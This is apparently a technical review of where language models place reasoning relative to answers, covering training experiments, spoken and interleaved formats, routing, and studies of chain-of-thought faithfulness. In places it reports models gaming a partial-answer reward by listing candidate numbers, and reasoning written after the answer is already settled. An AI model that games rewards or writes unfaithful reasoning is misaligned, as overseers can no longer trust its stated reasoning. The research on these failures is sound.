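Li and colleagues suspect that text before the answer slows learning. When the model writes only an answer, the reward depends directly on those few tokens. When it writes a long reply, the reward also reinforces or discourages hundreds of reasoning tokens that may have had no effect on the answer. On a set of spatial questions and on the puzzles, accuracy during training rose faster when the explanation came after the answer than when the thinking came before it.

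Training without reasoning was also faster. On the spatial task, training the smaller model took 139 minutes with answers alone, 408 minutes with explanations after the answer and 599 minutes with thinking before it. The model has to write many complete replies during reinforcement learning, so stopping after the answer would save time only after training.

### Mathematics

On mathematics problems, the ranking reverses once the model is large enough to reason usefully. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.28% on the word problems in MathVista when it reasoned first, 63.98% when it explained its answer afterwards and 56.45% when it gave only the answer. The 2-billion-parameter model's scores were much closer together, at 52.15%, 50.54% and 49.46% respectively. Much of the smaller model's reasoning was trivial and contributed nothing to the answer.

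The gap is larger in text-only models. Post-reason tuning raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on AMC 10 to only 34.2%, while the untuned model scores 93.3% when it thinks first. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order, because the model learned to think first in earlier and much more extensive training. But it shows that training a model on explanations is far from replacing the steps it writes before answering.

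Even a model as small as GPT-2 can improve by learning to write out the reasoning steps. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2023) trained a 774-million-parameter version on a larger model's reasoning and improved its results by 8.23% on GSM8K and 16.20% on SVAMP, both sets of arithmetic word problems. The reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained in the same way, but on far longer rationales.

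### What could explain the different results

A simple formula accounts for much of the disagreement. Let a be the student's accuracy when it answers directly after training. Suppose it writes sound reasoning with probability g, and answers correctly with probability h after sound reasoning and b after unsound reasoning. Reasoning first is more accurate when:

g · h + (1 − g) · b > a, which means g > (a − b) / (h − b)

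Suppose that on a commonsense task the student is right 71% of the time when it answers directly, 95% of the time after sound reasoning and 30% of the time after unsound reasoning. Reasoning before the answer then improves accuracy only if the reasoning is sound on more than 63% of questions. If the corresponding figures for a mathematics task are 13%, 95% and 2%, sound reasoning on only 12% of problems is enough. These figures are hypothetical, but the direct accuracies are close to GPT-2's score on CommonsenseQA and Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K.

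The formula also fits the effect of model size, because larger students reason soundly more often. In the robot experiment, g probably falls with each wrong turn, whereas a model that acts directly has no faulty description to follow.

Explanations after the answer raise accuracy in some experiments and lower it in others, and their length may be part of the reason. The successful cases mostly used short explanations, which averaged 36 tokens for Wadhwa and colleagues and were at most 20 tokens for Singh and colleagues. The robot's reasoning must have been much longer, judging by the extra 28 seconds it took to write. When the explanation is short, the answer accounts for a larger share of the training loss, and a higher proportion of the explanation's words are useful.

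The content of the question probably matters too. Words such as "strength" and "faster" can help a language model pick which facts to use. They help less when the hard part is judging distances in an image or recognizing a doorway, which may be why text explanations worked poorly on puzzles and navigation. No experiment has varied explanation length, student size and task type together, so it is unknown how much each one matters relative to the others.

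### Tuning on answers alone

Developers often have only questions and answers for their task. If they fine-tune a reasoning model on these, each training target either starts with the answer or has an empty thinking block before it. Training raises the probability of answering immediately, and because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, the probability of starting to reason must fall. The model can therefore stop reasoning before it answers, even if the training data contained no examples of bad reasoning.

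The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the task. If tuning made Qwen3.5-27B skip its thinking, its GSM8K score could fall from 97% to about 47%, the score it gets with thinking turned off. The loss would be small on questions that only require recalling a fact or looking briefly at a picture.

Answer-only training can also lower accuracy on the task the model is trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B to classify images, with four examples per category. Average accuracy across 11 datasets rose from 62.21% to 70.65%, but accuracy fell on four of them, including from 70.8% to 41.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

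The lack of reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because reinforcement learning on bare answers averaged 84.39%, compared with 81.25% for reinforcement learning with thinking. The supervised loss pushed the model toward a fixed set of labels, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers the model had produced itself.

A reward for correct answers can shorten the reasoning even if the format requires a thinking section. In the classification experiment, reply length dropped sharply at certain points in training, while accuracy rose. The model had apparently learned to earn the reward with very little reasoning.

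Such a reward also does nothing to make the reasoning agree with the answer. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the conclusion from the thinking section of each reply and compared it with the final answer. The two often disagreed, especially on reasoning tasks such as puzzles. When they did, the final answer was right much more often than the extracted conclusion, so the model wasn't simply copying its answer from the reasoning, and causal faithfulness was weak. Replies with such a mismatch were also less accurate than the model's replies overall.

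Qwen2-VL is an ordinary instruction-tuned model that learned its thinking format during the experiment. A reasoning model with long prior training might retain its habits better, or it might keep writing fluent reasoning that is less and less related to its answers.

Including rationales in the training data trains the model to keep reasoning, and making them a separate task does this without slowing down its answers. Wang and colleagues' robot model could still write out its reasoning when given the prompt for rationales. But it often chose the right action even when that reasoning was mediocre, and because it generates the two separately, the written reasoning can't have produced the action.

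## Formats that mix answering and reasoning

Hybrid formats can give the user something to read or hear much sooner than reasoning first does, often with little loss of accuracy, but most don't deliver the final answer much sooner. The main risk is that the user sees or hears a wrong start, because the early words can draw only on the reasoning generated before them.

In the table, r stands for reasoning and y for text meant for the user:

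| Format | Order of generation | What the early words can draw on | What the final answer can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answers | r₁, y₁, r₂, y₂, …, rₙ, yₙ | The question and r₁ | Everything before it |
| Reasoning while speaking | Speech and silent reasoning in short turns, or in two parallel streams | The question and the reasoning so far, if any | Most or all of the reasoning |
| Answer, check, revise | y₁, r, y₂ | The question only | The question, the first answer and the check |
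| Optional thinking | Either y, or r and then y | No separate early words | The question only, or the question and r |

### Partial answers between stretches of reasoning

Many problems have useful intermediate results. Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to show these results as soon as they reach them. In one example, the model has to find the product of the nonzero coefficients in the expansion of (x − 2)²(x + 2)². It reasons briefly and shows (x² − 4)², reasons again and shows x⁴ − 8x² + 16, and then works out the final answer, −128.

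Models could follow this format from the prompt alone, with somewhat lower accuracy. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on two kinds of questions: logic puzzles about which characters are telling the truth, and questions that require three or four linked facts. Both datasets include the correct intermediate answers, so a program can grade the partial answers too. Before scaling, the reward had three parts:

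- 1 point for the correct format, or −1 for an incorrect one
- 2 points for a correct final answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for an unreadable one
- up to 0.5 points for correct partial answers

The partial answers earn a reward only if the format and the final answer are correct and the model's accuracy hasn't dropped noticeably since the previous batch of training questions. When the researchers rewarded partial answers unconditionally, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 41.6% to 39.2%. They suspect it optimized for the partial answers at the expense of the final one.

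A model that finds all the required partial answers gets the full 0.5 points. Otherwise it gets:

0.5 · (1/m) · Σ 1/kⱼ

Here m is the number of required partial answers, and kⱼ is the step at which the model first gave correct answer j. If the model finds two of three answers, at steps 1 and 2, it earns 0.5 × (1 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.25 points.

A partial answer must match the expected one exactly. An earlier version accepted any text containing the right answer, and the models learned to list many candidates, such as 41, 42 and 43. The formula still deducts nothing for wrong partial answers, so a model can show the user a wrong result, show the right one a step later and receive the full reward.

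These are the averages over five benchmarks. The last column shows how far into the reply the first answer token appears:

| Model | Training | Correct | Position of first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reasoning first | 42.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Partial answers, not rewarded | 41.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Partial answers, rewarded | 50.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning first | 70.3% | 90.3% |
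| Qwen2.5-7B | Partial answers, not rewarded | 70.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Partial answers, rewarded | 74.3% | 16.1% |

Xie and colleagues describe these results as a cut of more than 80% in time to first token and an accuracy gain of up to 19.3%. The accuracy gain is relative, and equals 8.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger one. They measure time by position in the reply, not in seconds.

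Replies averaged 401 tokens with reasoning first and 369 with rewarded partial answers, which allows a rough estimate of the wait in seconds. At 50 tokens per second, the first answer token would arrive after about 1.2 seconds with rewarded partial answers, instead of about 7 with reasoning first. The complete reply would take 7.4 seconds instead of 8.0, so the user would get the final answer only slightly sooner. That saving comes entirely from the logic puzzles. On the other four benchmarks, replies with rewarded partial answers were longer than those with reasoning first.

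The accuracy gain appeared with all three reinforcement learning algorithms the researchers tried, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain because three of the five test sets had only 198 questions, and the researchers reported whichever saved version of each model scored highest on the test, which favors lucky results.

The timing of the partial answers also seems to matter. In another version, the smaller model finished all its reasoning before listing its partial answers and then its final answer. With the same reward, it averaged 33.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when it gave each partial answer as it went. Giving partial answers along the way may help because later reasoning can build on a clear result. If so, a wrong partial answer can also cause errors in the reasoning that follows.

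It is unclear whether users would find the partial answers helpful. For someone who needs the number −128, the partial answer (x² − 4)² shows that the assistant is making progress but has little other use. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to compare replies to 126 problems that all the versions had solved. It chose reasoning first over unrewarded partial answers by 53.4% to 46.7%, but rewarded partial answers over reasoning first by 51.4% to 48.6%. On the kinds of problems that the models had not trained on, it still chose reasoning first more often.

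### Spare time during speech

A reader can skip written reasoning, but a listener has to hear a spoken reply in order. If the assistant reasons before answering, the listener has to either sit through the reasoning or wait in silence until it is done.

Speech models can also generate tokens faster than playback uses them. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that current models can generate over 100 tokens per second, while playback needs about 12.5. During ten seconds of speech, which would use about 125 tokens, a model could generate about 875 more for silent reasoning.

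Mini-Omni-Reasoner alternates two spoken tokens with eight silent reasoning tokens. At 100 tokens per second, it generates 20 tokens of speech and 80 of reasoning each second. In its training data, the reasoning is about twice as long as the spoken reply, so a 40-token reply comes with about 80 tokens of reasoning. The model completes this reasoning in ten rounds, along with the first 20 tokens of speech, so only the second half of the reply can draw on all of the reasoning.

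In *Thinking-while-speaking*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) alternate longer stretches of thinking and speech. Their system, InterRS, speaks a phrase or short sentence at a time and thinks about the next one while the current one plays. Each stretch of thinking is about four times as long as the speech that goes with it.

Two other systems separate reasoning from speech. *Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one model, one to reason and one to speak. After every 80 tokens of reasoning, the speaking copy receives all the reasoning so far and generates another 100 tokens, 20 of text and 80 of audio. The reasoning always comes before the reply in the speaking copy's context, so that copy can work almost as it would in an ordinary reasoning-first format.

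*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the main model reasons without interruption while a much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, makes short remarks about the task and the progress so far. When the main model finishes reasoning, it gives its final reply, which can draw on both the reasoning and the remarks. The remarks don't feed back into the reasoning, so a bad remark can harm the final reply but not the reasoning.

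### Training a model to think between phrases

A model trained to reason first has not been trained to respond before its reasoning is finished, so the developers of all four systems built new training data.

For Mini-Omni-Reasoner, Xie and colleagues converted 3 million written math problems into speech. Their main concern was that the spoken reply would state an answer the model had not yet worked out, so they had the reasoning begin with the first calculation and the speech begin with a few introductory words. They then used a GPT model to check each example and discarded those in which the speech got ahead of the reasoning. They trained the model first on ordinary reasoning, then on alternating between reasoning and reply in text, and finally on doing so with spoken questions.

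Wu and colleagues took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and deleted some of the later steps, but kept the full reply as the training target. This taught the speaking copy of the model to reply sensibly from partial reasoning.

Du and colleagues used only about 12,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning. Along with correct answers, they rewarded thinking segments close to a target length:

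score = max(0, 1 − ((L − T) / (T/2))²)

L is the segment's length in words and T is the target. With a target of 40 words, a 40-word segment scores 1, a 50-word segment scores 0.75, and a segment of 20 or 60 words scores 0. In a test on math problems, this reward reduced the average total length of the thinking from 129 to 105 without changing accuracy. Predictable lengths matter more in speech than in text because a segment that is too long causes a pause.

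Another reward encouraged the system to make its spoken parts understandable without the silent ones. In one problem, Djibo is 17, and five years ago his age and his sister's added up to 35. An earlier version of the system said aloud that "the equation is 12 + x = 35", although it had defined x only in its silent thinking. The final version said that his sister was 23 then and is 28 now.

### Accuracy of the spoken systems

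All four teams used Spoken-MQA, a set of spoken arithmetic and word problems. The think-aloud figures cover only the word problems.

| System | No silent reasoning | Silent reasoning first | Reasoning while speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni-Reasoner | 63.7% | not tested | 68.6% |
| InterRS | 42.2% | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| Mind-Paced Speaking, think-first | 70.6% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Mind-Paced Speaking, speak-first | 70.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
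| Think-aloud | 74.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |

Mind-Paced Speaking uses two copies of a model, one to reason and one to speak. In the think-first version, the first copy reasons for 80 tokens before the second starts speaking. In the speak-first version, both start at the same time.

Within each row, reasoning while speaking was at most 2.3 points less accurate than reasoning first. The systems use different base models, so differences between rows are weak evidence about the formats. For example, Mind-Paced Speaking is built on Step-Audio 2, which scored 88.8% without this training, higher than the other systems' final scores.

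Mini-Omni-Reasoner and InterRS both use Qwen2.5-Omni-3B as their base model, but InterRS scored about 6 points higher with far less training data. Its longer segments may work better than switching every few tokens, but its training also included reinforcement learning, which could also have contributed. Mini-Omni-Reasoner's 4.9-point gain is measured against the base model, which reasons aloud and scored 63.7%. The base model had not trained on the 3 million math problems, so some of the gain may come from practice with math.

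InterRS's advantage over quick spoken reasoning is also smaller than the average gain of 13% that Du and colleagues report over four test sets suggests. Training had lowered the comparison model's score on Spoken-MQA from 69.4% to 53.2%, and InterRS beat the model's original score on that test by 5 points.

### Silence and time to the answer

Mind-Paced Speaking generates 762 tokens before the first word of its reply when it reasons first, 80 in the think-first version and none in the speak-first version. At 100 tokens per second, the delays would be 7.6, 0.8 and 0 seconds, plus a moment to start the audio.

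A fast first word doesn't guarantee a fast answer, since the answer may come at the end of a long reply. Mini-Omni-Reasoner's replies averaged 43 words, compared with 116 for Qwen2.5-Omni. At 150 words per minute, those take 17 and 46 seconds to say. The shorter replies probably save the listener more time than the immediate start does.

Ao and colleagues measured silence and delay separately. At 40 tokens per second, their model reasoned in silence for 12.8 seconds. With remarks to fill the time, the listener heard only 0.36 seconds of silence, but the final reply started an average of 4.3 seconds after the reasoning ended because the current remark had to finish first. To limit this delay, the system starts a new remark only when the last one has finished and the model is still reasoning, and it cancels any waiting remarks once the reasoning is complete. Without these rules, the extra delay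 was 19.9 seconds.

Faster hardware makes the remarks less worthwhile. The silent model's 12.8 seconds correspond to about 510 tokens, which would take 3.2 seconds at 160 tokens per second. At that speed, the remarks added 5.7 seconds, so the listener would wait almost 9 seconds for the final reply instead of about 3. A system like this should probably skip the remarks when it is likely to finish soon.

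Three annotators compared 50 think-aloud replies, which included remarks during reasoning, with versions that were silent during reasoning. They preferred the think-aloud version 85.3% of the time and found it more responsive 99.3% of the time. However, they were judging recordings rather than waiting for answers they needed, and the comparison didn't include a simple filler such as "Let me think".

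### When speech gets ahead of reasoning

The speak-first version of Mind-Paced Speaking did worse than reasoning first on plain arithmetic, scoring 77.3% compared with 89.0%. On word problems it did slightly better, scoring 94.9% compared with 93.6%. Word problems make up almost 90% of Spoken-MQA, so the two overall scores barely differ.

The speaking copy produces 20 text tokens before it receives any reasoning. In one word problem, Robin's hair is 16 inches long, he cuts off 11 inches and it grows by 12. The reply begins by repeating the question: "Robin's hair started at 16 inches. He cut off 11". By the time the model has to state a result, it has the reasoning it needs, and it correctly answers 17 inches. A bare sum has no story to repeat, so the model is likely to answer within the first 20 tokens, in which case it answers directly, before the reasoning can have any effect.

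Speaking first can also lower scores in conversation. On the harder English tasks of URO-Bench, a set of spoken dialogue tests, the speak-first version averaged 74.8 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for think-first, 83.3 for full reasoning first and 65.1 for no reasoning. A delay of 80 tokens therefore seems well worth it unless the assistant has to respond instantly.

### Reasoning while the user types

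An assistant can also reason while it waits for the user's next message. Wang and colleagues describe "proactive thinking", in which the model guesses several replies the user might send and starts reasoning about how to respond to each. A model that generates 100 tokens per second can produce 2,000 tokens while the user types for 20 seconds.

When the real message arrives, a small text-comparison model picks the closest guess. The main model then goes through the reasoning it prepared for that guess, keeping each token with probability:

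min(1, ℓ · p(token | actual message) / p(token | guessed message))

The number ℓ sets how lenient the check is. Wang and colleagues used 5, so the model always keeps a token that is at least a fifth as likely given the real message as it was given the guess. A token that is a tenth as likely has a 50% chance of staying. At the first rejection, the model discards the rest and continues reasoning from there using the real message.

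Their method needs no extra training. They tested it with simulated users on the medical consultations of AgentClinic and two other tasks. In 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an object, and in IN3 it tries to find out what a user wants from a vague request. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B:

| Task | Reasoning after the message: wait per turn / correct | Proactive thinking: wait per turn / correct |
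|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 2.15 s / 81.1% | 1.03 s / 82.7% |
| AgentClinic | 2.56 s / 46.7% | 1.43 s / 47.4% |
| IN3 | 3.04 s / 83.0% | 2.32 s / 83.7% |

Across the four models tested, proactive thinking reduced the wait by 49–82% in 20 Questions, 36–44% in AgentClinic and 24–35% in IN3. The savings shrink as the user's replies become harder to predict. One of the guesses matched the meaning of the user's reply every time in 20 Questions and 58% of the time in AgentClinic.

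Wrong guesses about the reply slow the model down but don't make it less accurate. When the researchers deliberately gave the model a wrong guess in 20 Questions, the wait rose to 2.56 seconds, 0.4 seconds longer than with no preparation. The model still got 83.0% of the games right, because the check removed reasoning that didn't fit the actual reply. Preparation also helps less when the user types quickly, because the model has less time to prepare.

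Proactive thinking avoids the early commitments of the spoken systems because the answer still comes after all the reasoning it can draw on. But it takes extra computation, since the model throws away the reasoning for every guess it doesn't use. The waiting times also assume an ideal server that can stop its preparation instantly and reuse the work.

### Answering, checking and revising

In the cafeteria example, the hybrid reply starts with "Probably 27", checks the sum and ends with 9. Its probability has three parts:

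p(y₁ | x) · p(r | x, y₁) · p(y₂ | x, y₁, r)

The first answer, y₁, is a direct answer, so only the revised answer, y₂, can benefit from the check.

Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, c the share of wrong answers that the check corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The final accuracy is:

a · (1 − s) + (1 − a) · c

Checking a first answer improves accuracy only if (1 − a) · c is greater than a · s, where a is the share of first answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and s is the share of right answers it spoils. If half of the first answers are right, c has to be greater than s. If 90% are right, c has to be more than nine times s. Checking can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions even if it raises accuracy on hard ones.

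If the check ignores the first answer and solves the problem from scratch, the revised answer should be about as accurate as an ordinary reasoned one. Existing scores then put limits on both rates. Sin and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy with and without thinking, which gives these bounds:

| Benchmark | Direct answer correct | Reasoned answer correct | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
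|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.7% | 97.4% | at least 95% | at most 6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.0% | 87.1% | at least 62% | at most 20% |
| GPQA | 49.9% | 78.0% | at least 56% | at most 44% |

On GSM8K, answers given after reasoning were wrong on only 2.6% of problems, so reasoning can't have turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than that. On GPQA, the possible range for this rate is too wide to show whether it is a serious problem.

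A model that actually checks its first answer may do worse than one that starts over, because it reads that answer and may justify it instead of correcting it. In the model graders that Villuri and colleagues studied, reasoning changed the first verdict on at most 5.5% of pairs. The rate may be low because the first verdicts were good or because the graders tended to keep even wrong ones.

If every training example has a correct first answer, every check in the data ends in approval, and the model can easily learn to approve any answer. To learn to revise, it needs examples that start with a wrong answer and then correct it. The developer should leave the wrong answer out of the loss, because training on it would make the model more likely to produce it.

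A later correction may not help a user who has already seen the first answer. With the GSM8K scores above, 53% of users would see a wrong number first. If half of all users left without waiting for the check, only about 72% would leave with the right answer, even though 97% of the final replies would be correct. On a screen, the program can replace the first answer or mark it as provisional. A spoken assistant has to correct it aloud, and an agent that has sent an email or made a payment may be unable to undo it.

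Ao and colleagues give an example of a spoken mistake. Julia's boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet she rows, she rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model treats "64 seconds" as a typo and gives the distance aloud as 64 feet, which would lead to an answer of 12.8 liters. After the user corrects it, the model calculates that she is 80 feet from shore and the boat takes on 16 liters.

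The example is only an illustration, since the system can't yet handle interruptions. If the user had stayed silent, the false remark would have been part of the context for the final reply. The training data would have made the remark harder to retract, because Ao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write remarks that didn't contradict the final reply and then adjust the reply to follow smoothly from them. This makes the speech more coherent but gives the model few examples of retracting a remark.

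A developer can hide the first answer until the check is finished, but the user then waits at least as long as if the model had reasoned before answering.

### Choosing whether to think

An assistant can reason only when a question seems to need it, instead of showing an early answer to every question. Developers can make this choice in advance for a whole application with the effort settings that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, or use a router to make it for each question. The router can be a separate classifier, or the assistant can begin its reply with a token that turns reasoning on or off.

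To train the second kind, a developer can reward correct answers and subtract a small cost, k, for thinking. If the model is right with probability d when it answers directly and t when it thinks first, thinking earns the higher expected reward when:

t − d > k

With k = 0.05, thinking first is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 points. For the Qwen2.5-32B model that Kurtulush tested, it adds 54 points on GSM8K but only about 2 on MMLU, so the model should think first on GSM8K and answer MMLU questions directly.

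The choice between modes can be hard to learn. It depends on one token, while hundreds of reasoning tokens share the same reward, so the developer may have to give that token extra weight. A model that rarely tries one of the modes also gets little evidence of how well that mode works. Du and colleagues warn that models that can choose their format often stop reasoning to keep their replies short.

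Mistakes in the two directions have very different costs. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, with accuracy of 95% directly and 96% with thinking, and 20% are hard, with accuracy of 30% and 90%. Thinking takes 16 seconds:

| Choice | Accuracy | Average thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 82.0% | 0 s |
| Always think | 94.8% | 16.0 s |
| Perfect router | 94.0% | 3.2 s |
| Router that skips thinking on a quarter of hard questions | 91.0% | 2.4 s |
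| Router that thinks about a quarter of easy questions | 94.2% | 6.4 s |

These figures are hypothetical, but some measured losses in accuracy from skipped thinking are larger. In the tests by Sin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 68 points lower on AMC 8 with the prompt that led it to skip most of its thinking. Skipping can hurt accuracy even on problems that look easy, such as the GSM8K problems with at most three calculations in Kurtulush's tests.

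Accuracy alone can also understate what is lost when a model skips thinking in a conversation. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B play 20 Questions, thinking raised its success rate only from 65.5% to 66.8% but cut the average number of turns from 19.9 to 14.0. A router trained only on success rates might skip thinking, and the user would then have to answer about six more questions per game.

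A router has to estimate a question's difficulty before the model has worked on it, and some hard questions look easy. The car-wash question is short and looks trivial, so it would probably get a direct answer, and models tend to wrongly recommend walking when they answer directly. The developer can avoid this guess by having the model start every reply with reasoning and stop reasoning once the answer seems settled, though this adds a short delay even on easy questions.

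## Whether reasoning shown before the answer produces it

Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but a model can also settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that leads up to it. Which happens depends heavily on the question. On easy questions, models usually give the same answer even when most of the reasoning is removed, while on hard ones the answer often changes as they reason. Even reasoning that shapes the answer can leave out other influences, such as a hint in the prompt.

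### Removing or altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged four sentences. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the assistant answer, and checked whether the answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning.

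The researchers also had another model rewrite one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to contain a mistake, then let the assistant continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The assistant had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

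The scores in the table are roughly the average share of answers that changed, so 0 means that the answer never did:

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% / 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% / 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% / 71% |
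| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% / 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% / 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% / 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% / 90% |
| ARC-Easy (easier questions from the same source) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% / 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the AQuA questions, but on less than 10% of the questions in OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so it must have made almost as many answers wrong as it corrected.

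According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cutting the reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. The error test can underestimate that influence. If the model corrects the error, its answer stays the same, and the test counts this as ignoring the reasoning. Up to a fifth of the inserted sentences may also have lacked a plausible error.

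Lanham and colleagues ran two more tests to see whether the reasoning might help through something other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra forward passes alone didn't help. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, so it's unlikely that the model was encoding hidden information in its choice of words. They ran these tests on a model from 2023, before developers began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning.

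### Following the answer sentence by sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied forced answer completion to recent reasoning models. After each sentence of reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends the thinking block and the start of an answer, so the model had to fill in the rest. The results form an answer trajectory:

A₀, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

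A₀ is the answer with no reasoning, and Aᵢ is the answer after sentence i. The last switch is the last point at which two neighboring answers differ:

t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁, or −1 if the answer never changes

Suppose a model writes seven sentences, and its answers A₀ to A₇ are C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D. The last switch is from A₄ to A₅, so t* = 4, and the last two sentences did not change the answer. The single B is a brief flip. Such flips occurred about three times per question in multiple-choice and numeric tasks. To remove them, Datta and colleagues also computed a smoothed trajectory, in which a new answer counts only after it has lasted for several sentences.

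For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the smoothed results:

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems with numeric answers | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 |
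| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 867 |
| Choosing a software tool | 1.2% | 856 |

The figure of 760 tokens is close to the plain average of the last column. Without smoothing, that average would be about 550.

The token counts also seem to leave out most of the tool-choice queries. The answer never changed in 98.8% of these queries, so all of their reasoning came after the answer had settled. Yet Datta and colleagues report that only 57% of the reasoning tokens came after the last switch. Their average probably covers only the queries in which the answer did change, about 12 out of 1,000. If so, 760 tokens is an imprecise estimate and too low for the queries as a whole.

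Answers changed more often on harder tests. They changed on 56% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and on 73% of the 2026 AIME problems. On AIME, 33% of the reasoning came after the last change, compared with 60% on GPQA-Diamond.

### Stopping once the answer has settled

An assistant could skip the reasoning after the last switch if it could tell when that point had passed. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to estimate this from the network's activations, h, after each sentence:

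m = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. When m is above a chosen threshold, the system stops the reasoning and prompts the model for the answer. With Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per query but lowered accuracy by about 2%. At 50 tokens per second, the user would get the answer 10 seconds sooner.

Stopping much earlier costs far more on math. These results are for a single probe that the researchers trained on all four tasks:

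| Task | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 533 | 2.0 points |
| Multiple choice | 1,025 | 10.6 points |
| Numeric answers | 502 | 1.3 points |
| Numeric answers | 861 | 7.7 points |
| Numeric answers | 1,048 | 19.2 points |

The paper's main text gives a loss of about 4% for saving 1,000 tokens on the numeric problems, but its detailed results give a loss of 19.2 points.

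If the model had to answer before any reasoning, its accuracy would fall by 14.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 60.3 points on the numeric problems. So reasoning can raise multiple-choice accuracy by about 15 points even if it leaves most of those answers unchanged.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Forced answers show what answer a model would give if interrupted. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead looked inside the network for the eventual answer before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no questions.

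They recorded the network's activations at the last token of the prompt. From 500 training questions, they calculated the average activations before a "yes" and before a "no", and subtracted one from the other:

w = average before "yes" − average before "no"

The probe's score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between w and that question's activations. A high score predicts "yes". Cox and colleagues report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

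| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% / 79.6% |
| Judging whether an action is socially acceptable | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% / 85.6% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% / 81.5% |
| Deducing the order of objects | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% / 78.2% |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning hardly affected accuracy. It did worst on deduction, where the models had to combine several statements and most models benefited from writing out the steps.

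A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Cox and colleagues tested whether w affects the answer by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. This technique, called steering, often turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Steering by the same amount in a random direction at right angles to w changed fewer answers, especially in the larger models.

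When steering changed the answer, the reasoning sometimes changed to support it. In one example, a model steered toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. In many cases, the stated facts were wrong and the conclusion didn't follow from them.

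The contradictory replies suggest that the answer doesn't always depend on the written reasoning. But steering was still on while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model toward the word "yes" or "no" at that point. Cox and colleagues note that separating these effects would require turning the steering off before the answer.

Their results may not apply to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer while writing, which is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. But this form of steering may just not work well on such models.

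### Comparing the network's answer with the text

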